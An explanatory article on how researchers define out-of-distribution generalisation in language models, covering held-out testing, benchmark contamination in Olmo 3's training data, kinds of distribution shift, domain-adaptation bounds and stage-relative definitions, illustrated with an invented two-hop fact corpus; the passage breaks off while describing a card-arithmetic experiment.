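# Definitions of out-of-distribution generalisation in language models

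## Training data, test data and what it means to generalise

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a trained model to do well on inputs unlike those in its training data. Researchers who study it in language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, agree on little beyond this definition. They differ on what "unlike" means and on which training data to compare the input with. As a result, one research group may treat a test score as evidence of generalisation while another does not.

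### How developers train a language model

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next in the training text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the aim as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t and the tokens after the bar are the text before it. At this level of description, learning a fact only means raising the probability of the tokens that state it. For example, if the training data contains "Ben was born in 1984", training raises the probability of "1984" after "Ben was born in".

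Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of general text produces a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes is generally not yet fit for specific practical uses. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected dataset, often instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

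Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the data for every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to prepare the models for long documents. Fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on better and worse answers side by side) and reinforcement learning follow. These stages overlap somewhat, because the team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data, which one would expect only in fine-tuning.

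### Held-out tests and the same-distribution assumption

To find out whether a model has learned something more general than its training examples, researchers test it on examples they held back. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) describe the classical form of this procedure in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. Researchers draw a training set and a test set from the same distribution D over labelled examples (x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer. They draw each example independently of the others, so the examples are independent and identically distributed, or IID. They then fit the model to the training set only and score it on the test set only.

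The training distribution is the probability of each text or example appearing in the data a model trains on. A test input is in-distribution if it comes from that same distribution, even if it never appeared in training. For example, an email that arrived this morning is new to a spam filter, but it is still in-distribution if it is the usual sort of email in the filter's training data.

The assumption that both sets come from D matters because a model picks up correlations and has no built-in way to tell which of them reflect a cause. Suppose that most of the spam in the training set contains the word "prize", and the filter learns to rely on it. As long as the test emails also come from D, "prize" is as good a clue in the test as it was in training, and the score on held-out emails is a fair estimate of how the filter will do on further email from D. If spammers then stop using the word,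 the estimate is of little use. Sculley and colleagues point out that theory also provides mathematical bounds on the error that need no held-out data, but those bounds are far too loose to use in practice.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, say that most of machine learning, in theory and practice, rests on the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, and that this rarely holds outside controlled research. Within that research, the assumption worked well. Sculley and colleagues had expected test sets to become unreliable after thousands of papers had reused the same few, and were surprised by research on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Models ranked in much the same order on newly collected pictures as on the old ones.

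### Why the term is harder to use for language models

A spam filter has an identifiable training set, so one can check whether a test email comes from the same source. This is harder to do for a language model because its training data is so large, it is trained in several stages, and companies are secretive about the process.

The problem people usually mention is size. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between in-distribution and OOD blurry for models trained on web-scale text. Sculley and colleagues go further, saying that the space of possible strings is so vast that the idea of testing whether two distributions over it are the same is arguably meaningless. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), broad pretraining can genuinely help a model with a new task, because the model may have met similar language or reasoning before,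 but a model can also look robust only because the test resembles its pretraining data.

When training data are public, researchers can check how closely test data resemble them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data for questions from well-known tests. They found at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. They also looked for semantic duplicates, training items that pose the same task as a test item in other words. One test exercise, for instance, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does this. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming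 exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did about 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Developers filter test questions out of their training data, but mostly by looking for matching strings. No single filter that the researchers tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

The group regards its counts as lower bounds, since it searched only part of the data and its automatic judge, another language model, missed many duplicates that people had spotted. That seems a little too confident, because the judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5 per cent of the pairs that were not duplicates. With a hundred candidates for every test problem, even a small error rate will produce a false duplicate for almost any problem. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs, which must have removed some of these errors. Even if the counts are still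 much too high, the finding means that "held out" cannot be taken to mean that a task is absent from the training data, since the same task may appear there in different wording.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that the idea of a single training distribution is too coarse for models trained in stages, because an input can be familiar from one stage but unfamiliar from another. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, of a kind that pretraining covered but fine-tuning did not.

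Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, and training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports scores.

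Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that "True hold-out has never been tried". That may well be right for large models trained on web text, but it is wrong for small models whose training data the researchers wrote themselves. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on invented facts so that they would know, for each test question, exactly what the model had and had not seen. Much of what researchers know about OOD generalisation in language models comes from artificial data of this kind, and a very small example is enough to show where the definitions differ.

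### An invented example

Imagine a corpus that states, for each of several thousand people, who their friend is and in what year they were born. All of it is made up for illustration. Eight of the people are enough here:

- Ana's friend is Ben, Carla's friend is also Ben, and Ben's friend is Dan. Ben was born in 1984 and Dan in 1979.
- Eva's friend is Finn, and Finn's friend is Ana. Finn was born in 1991.
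- Gina's friend is Hugo, and Hugo's friend is Ana. By an oversight, the corpus gives no birth year for Hugo.

Each of these statements is an atomic fact, a single stated relation. A two-hop question takes two atomic facts to answer. Answering "In what year was Ana's friend born?" requires the facts that Ana's friend is Ben and that Ben was born in 1984. Ben, who links the two facts, is the bridge entity. Wang, Yue and colleagues give the general rule that if h stands in relation r₁ to b, and b stands in relation r₂ to t, then following r₁ and then r₂ from h leads to t. In the example, h is Ana, r₁ is "friend", b is Ben, r₂ is "birth year" and t is 1984. They compare atomic facts to axioms and the conclusions that follow from them to theorems. In experiments of this sort, as in this example, the model has to produce the answer at once, without first writing down the bridge entity.

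Besides the atomic facts, the model trains on some two-hop questions together with their answers:

- In what year was Ana's friend born? (1984)
- In what year was Ben's friend born? (1979)
- Who is the friend of Carla's friend? (Dan)
- Who is the friend of Eva's friend? (Ana)
- Who is the friend of Gina's friend? (Ana)

The training data contains thousands more examples like these about other people, but none uses Finn's birth year or takes more than two steps. After training, the model is tested on five items.

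| Item | Test question | Right answer | What the training data contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In what year was Carla's friend born? | 1984 | Both facts, each of them also used in another two-hop question |
| B | In what year was Eva's friend born? | 1991 | Both facts, but Finn's birth year only as a bare statement, never in a two-hop question |
| C | In what year was Gina's friend born? | Not in the corpus | The fact that Hugo is Gina's friend, but not Hugo's birth year |
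| D | in waht yaer was anas freind bron | 1984 | The same question in ordinary spelling |
| E | In what year was the friend of Carla's friend born? | 1979 | All three facts, each used in two-hop questions, but no three-step question |

Item A looks like an ordinary held-out question. Item B differs from it only in how one fact was used in training. A person who had learned to chain facts together would hardly notice this difference, but researchers use it to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) questions. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state every atomic fact in training but build the two-hop training questions from only one group of facts. They label the other group "out-of-distribution", although the model trains on every fact in it. Their test sets include close counterparts of both A and B. *DiscoLoop* (2026), a paper on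 multi-step reasoning, also builds its OOD test from facts that the model has met only in isolation.

Item C is odd in another way, because the model can only get it right by a lucky guess, however well it has learned to chain facts. It is therefore unclear whether a wrong answer shows a failure to generalise or only that the model has not learned Hugo's birth year.

Item D is unusual only in its surface form. Suresh and colleagues count typos as OOD for a small model they trained on simple, cleanly spelled stories, which is easy to defend. They also added typos to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model trained on far more and messier data. With typos in only 5 per cent of the words, its accuracy fell from 66.7 to about 51 per cent. Despite this large drop, it is much less clear that these typos lay outside what the model had trained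 on, because text from the web is full of misspellings. In item E, every fact is familiar and has already appeared in two-hop questions, so only the number of steps is new.

Whether a test item counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on which of four definitions is used. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses the statistical definition, under which data are OOD when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues define the term relative to a stage of training, such as pretraining or fine-tuning, so that an input is OOD if it is unlikely under the data of that stage. Wang, Yue and colleagues apply a structural definition to two-hop questions, based on whether the model can apply a rule to combinations that were not used to train it on that rule. Sculley and colleagues call for novelty,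 meaning that no test item may be too similar to anything the model has previously encountered, but they don't specify how to measure similarity or how much is too much.

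## Out-of-distribution as a difference between probability distributions

The statistical definition compares two probability distributions over pairs of an input x and its right answer y. Let p(x, y) be the probability of a pair in training and q(x, y) its probability in the test. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts test data as OOD whenever p and q differ.

On this definition, OOD is a property of the process that produced a test set, since a single question has no distribution. Item A in the invented example is in-distribution only because whoever wrote the test picked it the same way as the training questions.

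### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

p(x) is how often an input occurs, p(y) is how often an answer occurs, and the bar means "given", so p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer to x. The usual kinds of shift come from changing one factor and holding the other factor in the product fixed.

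In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of a translation system trained mostly on news articles and then used on social media comments. The correct French translation of a given English sentence stays the same, but the English sentences are more informal. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) divides covariate shift into corrupted, adversarial, natural and temporal kinds, and applies the first three to film reviews.

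Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose that 30 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of other email contain the word "prize", in both the training and test data. If spam makes up 20 per cent of the training email, then 88 per cent of the training emails with "prize" are spam. If spam makes up only 2 per cent of the test email, that figure drops to 38 per cent. A filter that still deletes every email with the word will then mostly delete legitimate ones.

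In concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes. Michel's example is the detection of abusive language. Some people use the word "queer" as an insult, while others have reclaimed it. If the training labels treat the word as abuse and the test labels come from people who have reclaimed it, the same sentence has a different correct label in the test data.

These three categories can overlap. In the spam example, the share of spam among "prize" emails also changed, so p(y | x) changed along with p(y). Calling a change label shift means claiming that p(x | y) stayed the same, and that claim usually rests on a view about causes. Michel notes that covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the answer, and label shift when the answer causes the input, as an illness causes its symptoms.

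Three of the five test items in the invented example count as covariate shift, because only the questions differ from training and the right answers follow from the same facts. Item B needs a fact that no two-hop training question used, item D has typos, and item E needs an extra step. Covariate shift is not a very helpful category for someone who wants to know what a model has learned, because it groups a spelling mistake with a longer chain of reasoning.

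### Rare inputs and inputs outside the support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with nonzero probability. In a density shift, the support stays the same and only the frequencies change. For example, the training corpus might be 99 per cent English and 1 per cent French, while the test set is half English and half French.

The standard correction for covariate shift is to weight the error on each training input by q(x)/p(x), which makes the expected training error equal the expected test error. In the example, each French text gets a weight of 50 and each English text a weight of about 0.5. With few French texts, the estimate will be noisy but unbiased. If the corpus has no French, the weight for French texts involves a division by zero, and reweighting cannot help.

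The definition of covariate shift is also hard to apply outside the support of the training distribution. The conditional probability p(y | x) is p(x, y) divided by p(x), which is zero over zero for an input that training could never produce. For such inputs, saying that the right answers have not changed is an assumption about the world that can't be tested against the training distribution.

Michel describes a common case between these extremes, sub-population shift, in which the training data mix several domains and the test data mix them in different proportions. This is a density shift as long as every test domain appears in the training data. Much of the text that people call a new domain for a language model may fit this case, because the pretraining corpus already includes so many kinds of text.

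Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, uses "out-of-support" only for tests whose support has no overlap with that of the training data. His experiments predict numbers, not text, but they suggest that being outside the support is not a reliable measure of difficulty. On an artificial wave, the squared error of a standard neural network rose from 0.0002 inside the training range to 2.4 outside it. On readings from air-quality sensors, the same type of network had an error of 0.32 inside the range and 0.23 outside.

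### What the definition makes possible

The case for the statistical definition is that it is precise, that it applies unchanged to reviews, translations or pictures, and that one can prove theorems with it. An influential theorem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier h that sorts inputs into two classes, and it limits how badly h can do on a new distribution:

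ε_q(h) ≤ ε_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

- ε_q(h) is the error rate of h on the test distribution, which is what one wants to know.
- ε_p(h) is its error rate on the training distribution, which ordinary held-out data can estimate.
- d(p, q) is a divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions of inputs are. Take any two classifiers of the type in use and find the share of inputs on which they disagree, once under p and once under q. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these shares that any pair of classifiers produces.
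- λ is the combined error, on p and q together, of the single classifier h* that makes this sum smallest. It is low if one classifier could do both jobs well.

The proof starts from the fact that wherever h is wrong on a test input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The test error of h is therefore at most the test error of h* plus the share of test inputs on which they disagree. By the definition of d, that share is at most ½ d larger than the share of training inputs on which they disagree. They can disagree on a training input only if one of them is wrong, so the training share is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If the training error is 5 per cent, ½ d is 0.10 and λ is 0.03, the test error is at most 18 per cent.

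Usefully, researchers can estimate d without knowing the right answer to any test input. In the approximation Michel describes, they train another classifier to guess whether a text came from the training or the test distribution. If its error rate is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors.

When d is 2, however, the bound only guarantees an error rate of no more than 100 per cent. News articles are easy to tell from social media comments, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a sentiment classifier that moves from one to the other, even if the classifier does well. Michel cites comparisons in which the estimate of d was competitive with other measures at predicting how much performance drops in a new domain, so d can still help estimate that drop when the bound is uninformative. *Self-training through Classifier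 Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) also uses the bound loosely, as inspiration for a method of finding what an opinion is about in a new kind of text.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the full version for finite samples, which adds the term 4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m). Here m is the number of inputs sampled from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the classifiers can fit. This term alone exceeds 1 unless m is several hundred times V, a demanding condition for large neural networks. The distance d in the theorem also depends on the type of classifier, even though the definition of OOD may not depend on the model. The survey illustrates this with two intermingled samples that no straight line can separate but a curved boundary mostly can. The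 samples are therefore close together for linear classifiers and far apart for classifiers with curved boundaries.

Measuring λ requires correct labels from the test distribution. If the test reverses every label, so that each favourable review counts as unfavourable, any classifier's error rates on the training and test distributions add up to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes more generally that good performance on a new distribution is possible only if it is related to the old one in some way. The theorem expresses that relation through d and λ, which makes the assumptions explicit.

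### Farquhar and Gal's objection

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

This could happen because the definition covers some very easy tests. If the training data are film reviews from March, reviews from April are OOD because their word frequencies will differ slightly. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a clearer example. The training data are numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero, and the test data are numbers from a much narrower one, also around zero. The test is OOD, yet almost every number in it lies where training numbers are most common. A text equivalent would be a test containing only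 the question users ask most often.

The definition also covers tests that nobody could pass. Michel points out that reversing the labels of a binary classification task is only a change of distribution under this definition, even though the original and reversed tasks contradict each other. He calls the general definition "too broad to be realistic, let alone useful in practice". This seems right, because the claim that a model generalises out of distribution is almost uninformative unless the other distribution is specified.

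Farquhar and Gal propose dividing OOD data into four types instead of using the single term, and they offer a template for stating which shifts a piece of research covers. The four names can reasonably be read as follows, with an example of each from language.

| Type | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed distributions | The test applies some change to inputs like those in training | Familiar questions with typos, as in item D |
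| Related distributions | The test comes from another source that has something important in common with the training source | Social media comments, for a translation system that learned from news |
| Complement distributions | The test consists of what the training distribution leaves out | French questions, for a model that learned only from English |
| Synthetic distributions | Researchers construct the test to differ in a chosen way | Two-hop questions built around facts that no two-hop training question used, as in item B |

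On this reading the types overlap, since typos that a program inserts are both transformed and synthetic. Michel's category of local shift is much like the transformed type, and he concedes that for any two distributions, some transformation turns one into the other. The category is therefore useful only for transformations that one can state simply.

Even so, the four types are an improvement, because what we can reasonably expect of a model differs between them. A typo doesn't change the right answer, so it is fair to expect the model to find that answer. If an English-only model is given questions in French, the most we can expect may be that the system detects the problem and declines to answer. Detecting such inputs is a research field of its own, and the kind of shift matters there too. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) sorts examples into "background"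 and "semantic" shifts, and finds across 14 pairs of English datasets that the two main detection methods behave differently on the two kinds.

### Almost every long prompt is new

Calling an input OOD only if its exact text never occurred in training barely makes the definition stricter for long texts, because almost no possible long text occurs in training. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different strings of 20 tokens. A corpus of 10¹³ tokens, somewhat more than the 5.9 trillion of Olmo 3's pretraining, contains at most 10¹³ of these strings, or one in 10⁸¹, because only one starts at each token.

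Most of the 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish, but even if a writer has only ten sensible choices for each token, there are 10²⁰ sensible strings, ten million for every one that the corpus could contain. At a length of 100 tokens, even two choices per token give about 10³⁰ strings. A string is therefore unlikely to be in the corpus unless it comes from a text that people copy, such as a proverb, a software licence or a published test question. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues found logic puzzles from published tests word for word in Olmo 3's training data.

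So we learn very little about a prompt from the fact that it is new. Items A and E are equally new. If we took the corpus itself to be the training distribution, with zero probability for every text not in it, most fresh texts from the same source would lie outside the support, and hardly any test of a language model would be in-distribution.

A text's absence from a sample also doesn't show that it was less probable than the texts that appeared. If a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about eleven million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads will almost certainly never occur, because sequences with roughly 60 heads are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability.

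Zhang and Wischik make the same point about normal distributions in many dimensions, where the density is highest at the centre but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around it. They use it to explain a result that had puzzled researchers, from a model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained to estimate the density of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The model gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers from another collection than to new pictures from CIFAR-10. Zhang and Wischik think we should expect this if the house numbers sit inside the range of the photographs and vary less.

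They recommend asking how much more probable an input is under some other distribution than under the training distribution. This is the ratio q(x)/p(x) again, and a classical theorem shows that no other test separates two known distributions better. In practice, researchers rarely know q and have to choose a stand-in for it. As with Farquhar and Gal's objection, they have to specify what they are comparing the training distribution with.

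### Nobody knows the true distribution of text

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) states that nobody can measure the true shift in a real dataset, because this would require knowing the true distributions, including the training distribution p. It uses approximate measures instead. Shift is harder to measure in text than in tables, where each column has a fixed meaning. Michel observes that there is no agreed way to measure how similar two sentences are, let alone two distributions over sentences.

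The support of "the distribution of text" is a modelling choice. If p is the corpus itself, nearly every long prompt is outside the support. If p is the distribution that a language model has learned, nothing is outside it, because a standard language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability. Most researchers seem to mean something in between, such as all the English text that people might have posted online. But English speakers quote French, so whether a French sentence is outside the support or merely rare depends on how one defines this hypothetical population.

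The support is easier to define for numbers than for sentences. Nzoyem defines it as the range that the training points cover, so a sensor reading of 3.5 is inside the support if the training data included 3 and 4. Sentences have no obvious equivalent of this range unless one first converts them to vectors.

Whether item B, "In what year was Eva's friend born?", counts as out-of-distribution can depend on how it is described, even when the model and its training data stay the same. The exact string is new, but questions about the birth year of somebody's friend are common in the training data. Described as a two-hop question that uses Finn's birth year, the item has a probability of zero if such questions were deliberately left out of the corpus.

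Defenders of the statistical definition can reply that not knowing p is a practical difficulty, not a flaw in the definition. Researchers who need to know p can define it themselves. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes how they specify which variables cause which, let one of the causes change between training and test, and generate the data from that specification.

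*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) applies the idea to language models using strings of letters and rules for transforming them. For example, one rule replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, which turns APPL into NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCY into CCYN. Because the training data is known, each test can be classified by comparing its transformations with those used in training. A test is in-distribution if it uses the same transformations as training, partially OOD if training included some of its transformations but not the whole combination, and OOD if training included none of them.

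This reply is good but incomplete. Even in a controlled corpus, the program that generated the data defines the distribution, and the model is trained only on the data. One program might be unable to produce two-hop questions about Finn's birth year, while another could produce them but happens not to. Both could generate the same corpus and therefore the same trained model, yet item B would be outside the support of the first program's distribution and in-distribution for the second.

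This objection is hard to answer for a single fact but much weaker for a large group of facts. Suppose that ten people have Finn as their friend, and that a program includes each of the ten possible questions about his birth year with probability one half. All ten will be missing by chance about once in a thousand times. If the questions about 200 people like Finn are all missing, chance cannot explain it, and the gap is a real feature of the model's training data.

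## Which stage of training the test is compared with

So far, the invented corpus has been a single training set. Suppose instead that a model learns the atomic facts in pretraining and is trained on two-hop questions only in fine-tuning. Item B ("In what year was Eva's friend born?") then uses familiar facts in a new form of question, compared with the pretraining data. Compared with the fine-tuning data, the form is familiar and only the use of Finn's birth year is new. Calling the item OOD is therefore not very informative unless one also names the reference data, which is the training data against which an input counts as familiar or new.

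### The locus of a shift

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies 619 experiments from 449 papers on natural language processing along five axes. One axis, the locus, records the stages between which the data change. The other four are the motive for the experiment, the type of generalisation (to new languages or subject areas, for example), the type of shift, and the source of the shift, which may be natural or constructed by the researchers.

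| Locus | Where the data change | What the experiment can assess |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test | Between the only training stage and the test | A model, or the procedure that trained it |
| Fine-tune train–test | Between fine-tuning and the test, for a model with earlier pretraining | Mostly the fine-tuning procedure |
| Pretrain–train | Between pretraining and fine-tuning | Whether pretraining gives a useful starting point |
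| Pretrain–test | Between pretraining and the test, usually with no training in between | The pretrained model itself |
| Multiple loci | Between pretraining and fine-tuning, and again before the test | The whole sequence of training |

In a pretrain–train experiment, the final test set is an ordinary held-out sample of the fine-tuning data. The experiment still counts as research on generalisation because it tests whether pretraining on one kind of text helps with another. Most of the experiments in the review compared the test data only with the training or fine-tuning data, so they could not show what pretraining had contributed.

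Hupkes and colleagues also use the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers claimed to test generalisation but never examined how the test data related to the training data. In some cases the assumption was plausible on linguistic grounds. In others the researchers had no access to the training data, or had access but published no extensive analysis. The share of assumed shifts rose over the five years before the review. Hupkes and colleagues consider this a move in the wrong direction and attribute it mainly to the growing size of training corpora, many of which are private.

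An assumed shift may be real. The review itself assumes that very few pretrain–test experiments lack a shift, so it does not separate them from those that have one. It is hard to be confident in that assumption now that researchers have found published test questions word for word in Olmo 3's training data.

### A definition for each stage

The taxonomy describes whole experiments, but Wang, Liu and colleagues apply the idea to single inputs. Suppose training has K stages, and let D⁽ᵏ⁾ be the distribution of the data in stage k. An input x is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under D⁽ᵏ⁾ "in some specified sense". For example, x may have a probability below a threshold τₖ or lie outside an estimate of the distribution's support.

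Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Suppose a user pastes in a file that contains only the name of a function, a comment on what it should return and three sample outputs. Many public code files begin like this, so the input is in-distribution for pretraining, and a base model would probably continue it with the body of the function. But if every coding request in the fine-tuning data has the form "Write a function that...", the fine-tuned model might instead describe the file or ask what the user wants.

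Wang, Liu and colleagues class this as a failure to follow instructions, because the model has the knowledge it needs. More code in pretraining would do little to fix it, but rewording the request or adding a few such files to the fine-tuning data might be enough. Rewording would not help, however, with a question in the usual format about a software library released after pretraining ended, because the model needs the library's documentation.

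Naming the stage has an advantage over a single label because it suggests where to look for the cause, but it doesn't prove the cause. The model may also be unable to write the function, and asking for the same function in the usual format would test this.

The definition leaves two important choices open. One is what counts as "unlikely". Any particular long text is extremely improbable, so a fixed threshold would count every long prompt as OOD. The threshold τₖ therefore has to depend at least on length.

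A definition must also specify which stages of training count. Wang, Liu and colleagues call an input "foundation-model OOD" (a foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many tasks) if it is OOD with respect to some stage that is "operationally relevant" to the task. Fine-tuning datasets are narrow compared with the web, so almost any unusual request is OOD with respect to one of them. Whether the request counts as foundation-model OOD therefore depends almost entirely on which stages are "relevant", a word the paper does not define.

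Hupkes and colleagues address secrecy about training data. They call a stage fully observable if a representative sample of its data is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset are available, and unobservable if there is no sample. For many commercial models, pretraining is at best partially observable. One can still claim that an input is OOD with respect to pretraining, but in their terms the shift is "assumed".

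### The parameter coverage ceiling

Wang, Liu and colleagues also argue that some inputs lie beyond anything that adjusting a model can achieve. Let Θ be the set of parameter settings that developers could reach from the current model by any practical adjustment, and let ε be the largest error they will tolerate. The inputs within reach are

R = {x : some setting θ′ in Θ has an expected error of at most ε on x}

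The boundary of this set is the "parameter coverage ceiling". The paper claims that two kinds of input always lie beyond it. The first needs information that the model lacks and cannot derive from the data available when people use it, such as a private document or a recent event. The second needs more computational precision than any reachable setting can provide, such as exact arithmetic with many digits. The paper concludes that models need outside help, such as document search or a calculator.

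The abstract describes the argument as a proof, but the paper gives only a sketch and states that a rigorous version would have to define "feasible" precisely. The sketch is broadly convincing for missing information. If no available text indicates when Hugo was born, no update computed from those texts can supply the year. However, developers could fine-tune the model on a new document that gives the year. Document search needs that document too, so its advantage is that it is quicker and cheaper, which is a weaker claim than a limit on what parameters can hold.

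The formal definition doesn't quite capture the argument either. Developers can easily fine-tune a model to answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything. For any yes-or-no question about a private document, one of these two models is right. Some reachable setting therefore answers the question correctly, so the question is within R even though nobody knows which setting to choose. The definition could avoid this by requiring one setting to answer a large group of such questions, and by requiring developers to find it without knowing the answers.

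The case for arithmetic is much weaker. It rests on experiments in which networks failed at exact calculation beyond a modest size, and on theoretical limits that the paper says "suggest" a deeper cause. The failure of some trained models does not show that every reachable setting would fail. No information is missing, since a computer can generate as many worked sums as developers want. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products and a lot of addition, which is hopeless in one step but may be feasible if the model writes out its working over several thousand tokens. The paper lists breaking a problem into steps among the resources outside the model, so its ceiling may apply only to a model that answers at once.

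Calling this a distribution problem is also odd, because a fixed network that must answer in one step will fail on long enough numbers even if it is trained only on long multiplication. An input could be in-distribution for every stage of training and still be too hard.

### Words that pretraining had already covered

Tests of fine-tuned models can give misleading results if researchers overlook pretraining. A well-known case is COGS, a test from Kim and Linzen in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. Most of its test categories use a familiar word in a grammatical position where it never appears in the training set. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, and the test uses it as an object.

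For a model that learns only from COGS, "hedgehog" as an object is a new combination. But researchers also ran the test on T5, a Google model pretrained extensively on web text. T5 had presumably seen the combination often in pretraining, even though the fine-tuning data lacked it, so a high score could not show that T5 had worked out how to use the word as an object from its use as a subject.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, replaced these words with items that were new to both stages. In one version they used character strings absent from the pretraining data. In the other they gave each word a single new embedding, the vector a model uses to represent a token. T5 did worse on both versions than on the original COGS, and Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier scores had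 overestimated how well it generalises.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) repeated the comparison with models that had no pretraining, which helps check whether the replacement words are simply harder to learn. These models' scores did not drop drastically when the words changed, while those of the pretrained models did. The new words are therefore unlikely to be harder for every model. They may still be a particular problem for pretrained models, since a meaningless string or a fresh embedding is unlike anything those models processed in pretraining. Each replacement removes a familiar combination but also introduces an unfamiliar token. The drop is therefore good evidence that prior exposure had helped on the original test, but its size is a poor estimate of how much.

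Exposure to English words is also unlikely to be the only benefit of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on programming languages, did significantly better than untrained models on COGS and on SCAN, a test of turning simple English commands into sequences of actions. Code contains some English words in comments and variable names, but it is very unlikely to have covered the tested combinations as English web text does. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse, so the similarity of the pretraining data to the task matters. Some COGS tasks seem to be hard with or without exposure. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, discuss one on which no model had made any progress at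 the time of writing.

The same problem has since appeared in CLIP models, which match pictures to captions. Developers kept reporting higher scores on tests of whether a model attaches the right property to the right object. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which they knew which pairings of property and object the model had seen. Accuracy fell steadily as more of the pairings in the test were new.

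### A changed rule in post-training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compare the test with the last stages of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks and then changed a rule.

In the card task, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. For example, a jack, a 7, a 4 and a 3 add up to 24 under the training rule. Under the test rule they add up to 25, and a correct answer is (11 − 7 + 4) × 3. The prompt states which rule applies, so a model can solve the test problems by reading and applying it. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through a city. It gives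 its moves as compass directions in training and as "left", "right" and so on in the test.

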